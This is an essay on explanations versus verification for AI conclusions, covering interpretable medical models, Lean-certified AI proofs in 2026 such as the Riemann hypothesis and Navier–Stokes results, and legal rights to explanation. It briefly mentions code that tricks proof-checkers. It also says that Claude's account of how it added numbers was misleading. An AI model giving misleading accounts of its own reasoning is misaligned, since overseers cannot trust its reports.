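In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why the researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients.

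A less accurate system trained on one of the project's datasets produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered the combination of asthma and pneumonia dangerous, so they usually admitted these patients to hospital, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

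Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals couldn't reveal this. The asthma patients among them had also received intensive treatment, so predicting that they would survive was usually correct and raised the network's measured accuracy. The danger would have appeared only once doctors used the predictions, because the treatment would then have changed, a shift caused by the system itself.

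The researchers knew how to correct the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without those patients. They withheld the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, and the network would recommend sending them home too. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

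A simpler system had found the asthma pattern, and Caruana and colleagues infer from this that the network had learned it too. The inference is reasonable, but nobody showed that the network had learned the pattern, so the explanation that kept the network from being used was an explanation of a different model.

The readable rules also missed some problems. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to data on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients and trained a model of the form

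score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, changes the risk. Each fᵢⱼ shows the combined effect of two features, such as age and cancer. The model converts the total into a probability. It had 56 terms, and a doctor could view each as a graph and delete or redraw it.

The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the original project hadn't recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers in the 1990s were therefore right to fear other problems that their readable rules hadn't revealed.

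On this task, the new model was readable without being less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. A larger model of the same type, which predicted readmission to hospital, was harder to inspect. It used nearly 4,000 features, and Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model.

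Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the asthma pattern is right for some purposes. An insurer estimating how many patients will survive should include it, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who needs a bed. Accuracy figures can't show this difference because it depends on how people use the prediction.

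A randomised trial of the network could have exposed the problem, but only after some patients had been sent home and become seriously ill. This is a strong reason to inspect a model before its first use. The decision not to use the network may also have harmed patients, since it was more accurate overall and nobody knows whether it would have helped more patients than it harmed.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

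The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin generalised this lesson in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that developers should build readable models from the start. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which.

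She also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

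Later evidence partly supports Rudin's argument, including studies cited by Buijsman that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Epic's second model outperformed the more readable original everywhere, but this doesn't show that giving up readability improved the predictions. Epic had also switched to a newer definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and each hospital in the 2026 test had adjusted the model to its own patients. Rudin's argument is also harder to apply to mammograms, because a single pixel has no medical meaning that a doctor could check against medical knowledge.

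Two medical papers from 2021 criticised explanations that come after the answer. In *Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen argued that these explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. A doctor who reads one may believe she understands the diagnosis when she has only learned about the imitation. They wanted regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, using clinical trials where appropriate.

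Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that a heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing which feature there the model used. The doctor has to guess, and she will probably assume it was whatever she would have noticed. The paper recommends thorough validation rather than relying on such explanations. The later experiment in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from biased models supports this concern.

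More recent work suggests that both papers' objections apply only to some uses of explanations. Robbins argued in 2025 that a post-hoc explanation can suggest a connection worth testing, but this answers Babic and colleagues only when somebody carries out the test. In the 2026 experiment with law school admission questions, people caught more of an AI's errors when they could check its argument against the question, which is evidence against the view that explanations just invite agreement. MASAI's highlights may have helped in a similar way, since a radiologist can examine the marked spot herself, but this is a guess because the trial didn't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the scores.

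Inspecting a model once before use may also work better than giving its users an explanation each time. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's workings were less likely to correct its large mistakes. In the pneumonia project, researchers and doctors had time to discuss one strange rule, and they were looking for reasons not to use the model. A publication rule modelled on that project would require experts to examine the system and its training data before release, rather than require an explanation with every conclusion.

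### Where a record can replace an explanation

A track record needs enough similar cases to be informative. A system with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being right n times in a row. An error rate above 1% would make a run of 300 correct conclusions less than 5% likely, so after such a run people can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. After a run of ten, they can be equally confident only that the rate is no higher than about 26%. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the next one resembles them.

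Weather forecasts meet these conditions unusually well. ECMWF makes new ones every day and soon learns how accurate they were. Breast screening has slower feedback, but it involves many patients, and researchers can follow them for two years. Crack reports would also qualify if inspectors examined enough welds, including some that the model classified as sound. In all three fields, a published record, broken down by the conditions that matter, could reasonably replace an explanation. People outside the company should check the record, as the Epic case shows, and repeat the check when the software or the cases it handles change.

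A track record is much less useful for judging a one-off claim. If an AI system produces a new physical theory, its success on a thousand textbook problems is weak evidence that the theory is right, because the theory is interesting for the ways it differs from those problems. The system's stated confidence is also weak evidence, since nobody has been able to compare it with results on similar claims.

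Feedback can also be missing when there are many cases. An employer who rejects applicants on a model's advice never finds out how they would have done the job. The pneumonia researchers had thousands of outcomes, but they came from patients whom doctors had treated according to their own judgement. If the bridge model predicted that a repaired joint would last fifty years, the authority would have to decide whether to rely on the prediction long before anyone could know whether it was right. The authority would need an engineer's reasons for expecting the joint to last, or a plan to keep inspecting it.

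## Mathematical results published without an account people can follow

A track record is weak evidence for a new theorem, so mathematicians check the argument instead. They can do this only if somebody can read the argument, and since the 1970s computers have contributed to some arguments that nobody can read in full.

### Proofs that referees could not finish checking

The first famous example was the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey it, meaning go through it step by step and see that it holds. A mathematician who accepted the theorem was relying partly on a computer's work, much as a chemist relies on an experiment. Tymoczko thought that accepting the theorem changed what mathematicians meant by "proof", though he didn't claim that the theorem was false.

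Referees had the same difficulty with the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of text with very large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form that software could verify, which his team finished in 2014.

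Appel, Haken and Hales understood their own arguments. They could explain why checking a finite list of cases was enough, and they left only the checking to the computer. Early formal proofs in Lean, such as the one Commelin's team wrote for Scholze, also started from arguments people had already worked out. According to Computational Complexity, the mathematician Terence Tao recruited volunteers to formalise a proof that he and three colleagues had found, just to show that it could be done. AI systems can now write Lean code themselves, so a formal proof can appear before anybody has an argument to read.

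### How Lean checks a proof

A complete Lean proof can be three lines long:

```
theorem gap (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) :
    a - b = 0 := by
  exact Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le h
```

The first line names the theorem and lists its assumptions. a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and h is the assumption that a is no larger than b. The second line gives the conclusion, that a − b = 0. The third line is the proof, which applies an earlier result from Lean's library to h.

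Lean treats a statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. The library result turns any proof that a ≤ b into a proof that a − b = 0. Since h is a proof that a ≤ b, applying the result to h gives an object of the type the theorem requires, and the kernel accepts it. If the second line stated that a − b = 1, the types wouldn't match and Lean would reject the code. A long proof works the same way, using the objects from earlier steps in later ones.

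The theorem looks false, because 2 is no larger than 5 and 2 − 5 is −3, not 0. Lean accepts the proof because its natural numbers include no negatives, and its library defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. The code proves a true statement about that operation, but a reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense would believe something false. No kernel can catch this misreading, because the proof contains no mistake. Somebody who knows the definitions has to compare the formal statement with the claim it is supposed to express.

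Sometimes the code doesn't contain a proof. In April 2025 someone posted what he believed was a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a forum of the Lean community (2025). The number theorist David Loeffler replied that the last line only defined a statement without proving it, and that the statement wasn't the Riemann hypothesis. Code can also assume the conclusion as an extra axiom, or exploit a weakness in the software around the kernel. In another Lean community thread, Violeta Hernández distinguished code that tricks the software from code that validly proves the wrong statement, and pointed to a tool called SafeVerify as relevant to the tricks.

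### What came with the results of 2026

In 2026 AI companies announced solutions to a series of well-known problems, and what they gave readers to check varied a great deal.

| Result | Announced | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture (OpenAI) | 20 May | A companion paper by mathematicians |
| A by-product of work on the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | August | A paper, a review by two mathematicians, and Lean code |
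| The Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | 8 September | A paper and Lean code |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | The manuscripts, many with Lean code |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | No proof; a committee is considering the 1,147 pages |
| The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | A four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among a given number of points in a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's result was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The companion paper gave other mathematicians an account to start from, written by people who had already studied the argument.

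A failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis led Claude to a smaller result, which Anthropic released in August. Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. According to Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman examined the work to understand it and see how it related to earlier research, while a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version. Anthropic therefore gave readers a paper, a human review and a certificate for this result, three months before one of its employees released the Riemann proof without a paper. It could do so because two people were able to study the August result in a reasonable time.

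Nobody could have done the same for all 722 of OpenAI's October manuscripts. One referee spending two weeks on each would need about 28 years. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and some manuscripts later needed amendment or withdrawal. A rule requiring a certificate would have separated the verified results from the rest almost immediately.

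A rule that required only a written account might have held back very few of these results, since each came with a manuscript. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes much of what the companies have released in recent months as almost impenetrable to human minds. An explanation requirement for mathematics would therefore have to test whether some qualified person can follow the text, and such readers are in short supply.

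OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins physicists' description of the universe, stands on firm mathematical footing. Whether it does is one of the questions in the prize problem on the theory. OpenAI has not released the proof. Five physicists on what the company calls a "shepherding committee" will decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

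The conclusion is already public, but readers outside the committee have neither a justification nor an explanation, only the developer's word. The committee also has a harder job than the Kepler referees did, and fewer than half as many people. On the same day, OpenAI released the AI's output for two other problems, the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so experts everywhere could at least begin to study it.

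### A certificate for one proof and a paper about another

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes prize problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a paper and Lean code, which seems like the ideal combination of an explanation and a proof a computer can check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone willing to run the Lean proof can check the mathematics.

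On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the code doesn't match the paper. The Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a different solution to the problem from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

If OpenAI is right, there may be two good proofs, which benefits mathematics. But the kernel checked only the proof in the code, so the verification would not catch a mistake in the paper's argument. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem holds could easily assume that its argument was checked too, because the two proofs were released together. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was misleading in a similar way.

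A journal could deal with this by requiring the paper to name the Lean theorem that proves each main step. Reviewers would then compare pairs of statements, which is much less work than reading either proof in full, though they would still need to know both the mathematics and Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who knows both, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

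UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported that, as of December, people had not verified the Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as the Riemann proof. Yet only the Navier–Stokes result had a paper.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is defined at every complex number except 1. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, for well-understood reasons. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

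The checkers first had to make sure that Alpöge's code proved this and not something similar. This was easier because Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described well over a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Lean's functions need a value everywhere, so the library assigns the zeta function a value at 1 and then excludes that point from the hypothesis. Choices like this can go wrong, but the library's contributors had made them before there was a proof to fit them to, so Alpöge couldn't have picked a definition that made his task easier. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement of his theorem matched the library's.

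Computers did most of the remaining work. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his checks, which *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) summarises. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. By 22 November several independent checkers had accepted the proof, though Lean's own kernel was still rechecking it in full. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that dozens of people had recompiled the code, and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The last point means that the code did not simply assume what it was supposed to prove.

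HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that a checker called nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the proof and another, con-leche, took just over three. Sutherland also examined whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This tests the definitions, because a subtly wrong version of the hypothesis would probably fail to imply those statements.

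The other worry was bugs in the checkers. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib groups said that con-leche and a related program, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, though those formal proofs need assumptions of their own. The groups also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

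Before the results were in, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%. The Kepler referees needed years to reach the same confidence. After the certification, very little doubt remains about the theorem.

The certificate also shows exactly which versions of the hypothesis have been proved, which matters because mathematicians have proved many results that assume some version of it. The code covers the original hypothesis and a generalisation to a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the versions for wider classes of functions. Results that depend only on the covered versions became unconditional at once, and nobody had to understand the proof to use them. Results that assume a wider version are still conditional.

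### Why there was no readable text

Alpöge posted the files on his own website with a short note that sketches the idea. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces part of the sketch. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an argument for a similar statement in a simpler setting. His argument relies on a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a long chain of transformations. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X, so a count up to a million would need about a thousand transformations.

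Specialists may find the sketch useful, but it is far from a description that anyone could check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge took his account of the parts Claude worked out from a machine-written summary, and that he warns in a footnote that this account "might make zero sense". The central part of the sketch is therefore an explanation that a model produced after the fact, passed on by someone who couldn't vouch for it.

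Alpöge first said that a full written version would be unreadable, and mentioned a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. Many news outlets repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that on 23 November he wrote that it had been a joke. He also gave his reasons again: he "didn’t feel comfortable having any slop writeup attached to this problem" and didn't think he could produce anything readable himself. He accepted that the code was "full of garbage" but said that it compiles.

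The serious part of Alpöge's argument is a reasonable objection to a badly designed rule. Claude could have generated an English text within days, and that text might have satisfied a requirement for a written account. Mathematicians would then have spent months on prose that nobody had checked and that might, as with Navier–Stokes, have described a different proof. By publishing only the code, Alpöge at least made clear what readers were getting. His argument doesn't explain why he couldn't wait until he understood the proof.

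### Objections from other mathematicians

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to a news report excerpted on the blog Off the Kuff. Conrad isn't a neutral observer, because he was the doctoral adviser of Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on a rival proof for almost 12 years. But others whom the reports don't connect to Masullo made similar complaints. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal, who called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition first. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

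These objections, none of which is about whether the theorem is true, rest on the view, which Thurston held, that mathematicians work in order to understand. That view has unusual force here because, as Maynard remarked, basically no one had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true. A certificate settles the matter, but it adds less when everyone already believed the result than when the result is a surprise. Maynard nevertheless welcomed the proof because he expects it to lead to great understanding eventually.

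Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced Masullo's proof, a draft of more than 900 pages written without AI. Masullo described the draft as in no way fit for submission. Conrad considered it credible and without major gaps, but nobody had verified it. Masullo could explain his proof but couldn't yet show that it was complete, whereas computers soon verified the proof Alpöge had announced, which nobody could explain. An explanation requirement would have favoured Masullo's proof, even though the other was much more useful to someone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

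Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that Alpöge's announcement led his colleague Masullo to publish work despite gaps in its logic. If researchers expect an AI system to reach a result first, they have a reason to release drafts early, which may make the explanations people write worse.

### Whether explanations arrive afterwards

The first weeks after the Riemann announcement suggest that publishing an unexplained result doesn't always stop people from looking for an explanation. Within two days Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had drafted his guide for colleagues. Datta reports that by the end of November a team he doesn't name had compressed the code to some 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and confirmed that it was correct.

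How much closer this brings us to a readable proof depends on what Computational Complexity calls the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. If the factor is four and a page holds 40 lines, the original code would correspond to more than 100,000 pages of ordinary mathematics and the compressed version to about 475, which a determined group could study. The real factor may be very different, and a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, but the estimate shows that a proof can be unreadable when it appears and become readable later. Alpöge, too, expects most of his material to turn out to be unnecessary.

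OpenAI's October result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis, is a precedent. Researchers who analyzed it found many familiar ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford describes them as things that people had toyed with but hadn't managed to put together. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that it is completely different, so explaining it may take much longer.

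Others are less hopeful. Tao appreciated the progress but compared it to strip-mining, which extracts everything of value and leaves the landscape barren. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He may be proved wrong about this theorem, because the most famous problem in mathematics attracts enough readers. The hundreds of other problems that AI systems have solved since September lack that appeal. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes mathematicians with thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to pick through. A better test of whether explanations follow publication would be to count, in a few years, how many of the 722 October manuscripts someone outside OpenAI has written an account of.

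Authors can't be relied on to supply a missing explanation quickly, even when they intend to. Alpöge has promised to understand the argument and write it properly. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, he also recalled taking almost ten years to write up one of his theorems from his student days.

### Who could have held the results back

The Leiden Declaration recommends human descriptions of central arguments, and an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has also made recommendations on how such results are published, but neither set is binding. Alpöge released his proof without the description the declaration calls for, and the Lean and Mathlib groups congratulated him the next day.

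arXiv, the repository where mathematicians post papers before review, holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, no matter what tool wrote it. It can penalise authors who neglect this duty, and it caps submissions. These rules make it riskier to post unchecked text there and harder to post a lot of it. But they don't require the author to understand a correct proof, and they apply only to arXiv, so a company with several hundred manuscripts can still post them all at once on its own website.

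Journals can demand more, since a referee can reject a paper she can't follow. This gives them considerable power over academics, whose jobs and promotions depend on publications, but much less over an AI company, which can get the attention it wants from an announcement. Newspapers around the world will have reported the Riemann proof long before a journal could consider it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the largest reward, requires journal publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its rules do not explicitly require an explanation, but mathematicians might not accept a proof that nobody understands. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in December the institute had not decided whether to award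 Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete.

A prize can influence only people who want it, and OpenAI has said that it won't claim the one for Navier–Stokes. A million dollars is also a small sum for companies of this size. The institute's caution didn't slow wider recognition either. Once the certificate existed, most mathematicians and journalists treated the Riemann hypothesis as proved, whatever its status on the website.

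The Lean and Mathlib groups, whose statement turned a claim into an accepted result, could have refused to certify the proof until a readable account was available. But their certificate is valuable because it depends on programs that anyone can run, so Sutherland or any other competent person could have published the same findings without them. The groups certified the proof and said that they look forward to further discussion and explanation.

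Each of these bodies controls a form of recognition or a single outlet. Alpöge posted "remark.pdf" and 14 compressed archives of code on his own website, without using a journal or repository. Somebody soon copied the code to a public site, so even he could no longer have withdrawn it.

Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, is the only organisation known to have had a say in the timing. He dates the decisive step to 15 November and the full result to the next day. He messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it, and later wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" and that the company's leadership shared his view of how to proceed. Anthropic was about to be listed on the stock market, and Alpöge published the day after it was. He denies the cynical reading of that timing, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports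 that the company declined to comment. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone asked him to wait until he could explain the proof.

While a model is available only inside a company, the company can make an explanation a condition of using it for research. Such a condition would cover results posted on an employee's personal website as well as those published in a journal. Alpöge found the proof with an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI's October manuscripts also came from an unreleased model. OpenAI's Yang–Mills committee shows that a developer can withhold a proof, though OpenAI set the terms itself and announced the result anyway. This control lasts only until an equally capable model is on sale, when anyone who finds a proof with it can post the code.

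## Laws and court rulings that require reasons

Some legislatures and courts already require reasons for conclusions that a computer reached. They can bind everyone, whereas journals and prize committees can influence only people who want something from them. Nearly all of the existing rules concern decisions about a particular person, such as the refusal of a loan. Some forbid an organisation to act on the output of a system it can't explain. Others require only disclosure, and they differ in what happens if the organisation has nothing useful to disclose.

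| Rule | Who owes the explanation, and to whom | What they must explain | If they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, constitutional ruling of 2018 | A public authority, to the person it decides about | How the algorithm handled that person's case | The authority may not decide by algorithm alone |
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the processing, to the person | The procedure and principles it actually applied | It breaks the law, and a regulator can intervene |
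| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to the organisation using the system | How to interpret the output | The developer may not lawfully sell the system for high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The article sets no consequence for the decision |
| United States, Regulation B | A lender, to the applicant | The principal reasons for refusing credit | On the regulator's 2022 reading, the lender may not use the model |
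| South Korea, AI Basic Act | A company offering high-impact AI, to the people affected | The result, the main criteria and an overview of the training data | The duty ends where explanation is not technically feasible |

### France's bar on unexplained decisions

In 2018 the French parliament allowed public authorities to make more kinds of decisions about people by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before it took effect. They argued that officials would stop judging individual cases, and that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the authority using it would not know which rules it had applied.

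France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the law in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but set strict conditions. It reasoned that an authority does not give up its powers if the algorithm only applies rules and criteria that the authority defined in advance. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must describe the algorithm's main characteristics to the person affected on request. If describing them would reveal a legally protected secret, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person must also be able to appeal to officials who consider more than the algorithm's result, and the algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

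The court added that the authority must have enough control over the algorithm to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority checking and approving the changes therefore can't be the only basis for a decision.

That last prohibition wouldn't cover most models, because developers usually stop training a model before anyone uses it, and the model then no longer revises anything. An authority could rely on such a model only if it could meet the duty to explain each case in detail. The amendment that proposed this wording in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, was meant to prevent automatic decisions by algorithms that officials can't explain, and it gave deep learning (the training of large neural networks) as an example. The court didn't mention deep learning or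 define how much detail is enough. On a literal reading, large neural networks would fail this requirement, since nobody can yet explain in detail how one reached a particular answer.

The ruling covers individual administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. It doesn't apply to a private bank, or to a ministry that publishes a forecast. An authority can avoid the prohibition by having an official make the decision with the algorithm's help. It would still have disclosure duties because, according to Vie publique, the rules in France's administrative code also cover algorithms that only help officials decide.

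Parliament can make exceptions to those disclosure duties. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses one for university admissions, meant to keep the panels' deliberations secret. The court accepted the exception with the reservation that universities must publish their criteria afterwards and state how far they used algorithms. Applicants can therefore learn how a university judged applications in general, but not why it rejected theirs.

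### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had indicated that she might not be able to pay. CK asked how the company had reached that conclusion, and the dispute went to the EU's highest court.

She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article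 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision, even if another company decides what to do with the score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies if the other company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract.

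In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of a system does not excuse a failure to explain it. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

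The words "actually applied" come close to requiring an account of what caused the decision. In this case, Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite. The EU court held that if the Austrian court confirmed this, the company would have to explain the difference.

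An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a way to detect such discrepancies. Dun & Bradstreet would disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers. Anyone could then test whether the stated method produced those scores. The EU court did not give CK a right to this material. If a company claims that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to pass on. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

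This is a sensible compromise, but it moves the checking from CK to an official who may have neither the time nor the expertise to do it. It is also slow. An Austrian court issued a final ruling in her favour in October 2019, but more than five years later judges were still working out what the company had to tell her.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses a system it can't explain would be breaking the law with every fully automated decision of this kind, and regulators can fine it or order it to stop. The GDPR doesn't state that the organisation must stop using the system, but in practice the result could be close to the French prohibition if a regulator takes up the case.

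### The AI Act after the postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added two duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. One, in Article 13, requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. In lending, the developer owes this duty to the bank rather than to the applicants it refuses.

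That person has to rely on Article 86. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* gives the text, which lets her ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve the refusal. But the European Commission's *Article 86* notes that the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

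The two articles have different starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A bank could argue that the right therefore applies to no system until December 2027. An applicant could answer that legislators who wanted to postpone the right would have included Article 86 in the list of postponed articles. No court seems to have decided between these readings.

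The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank therefore has a reason to avoid significant improvements to the design of its existing scoring model.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s, long before anyone used neural networks to assess loans. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell below the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

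The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it would look strange. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

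In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for these rules, stated in a circular that a lender may not use a complex model if that means it can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the closest item on a standard form if that item wasn't the real reason. Read this way, Regulation B forbids private companies as well as public authorities from refusing credit without explanation.

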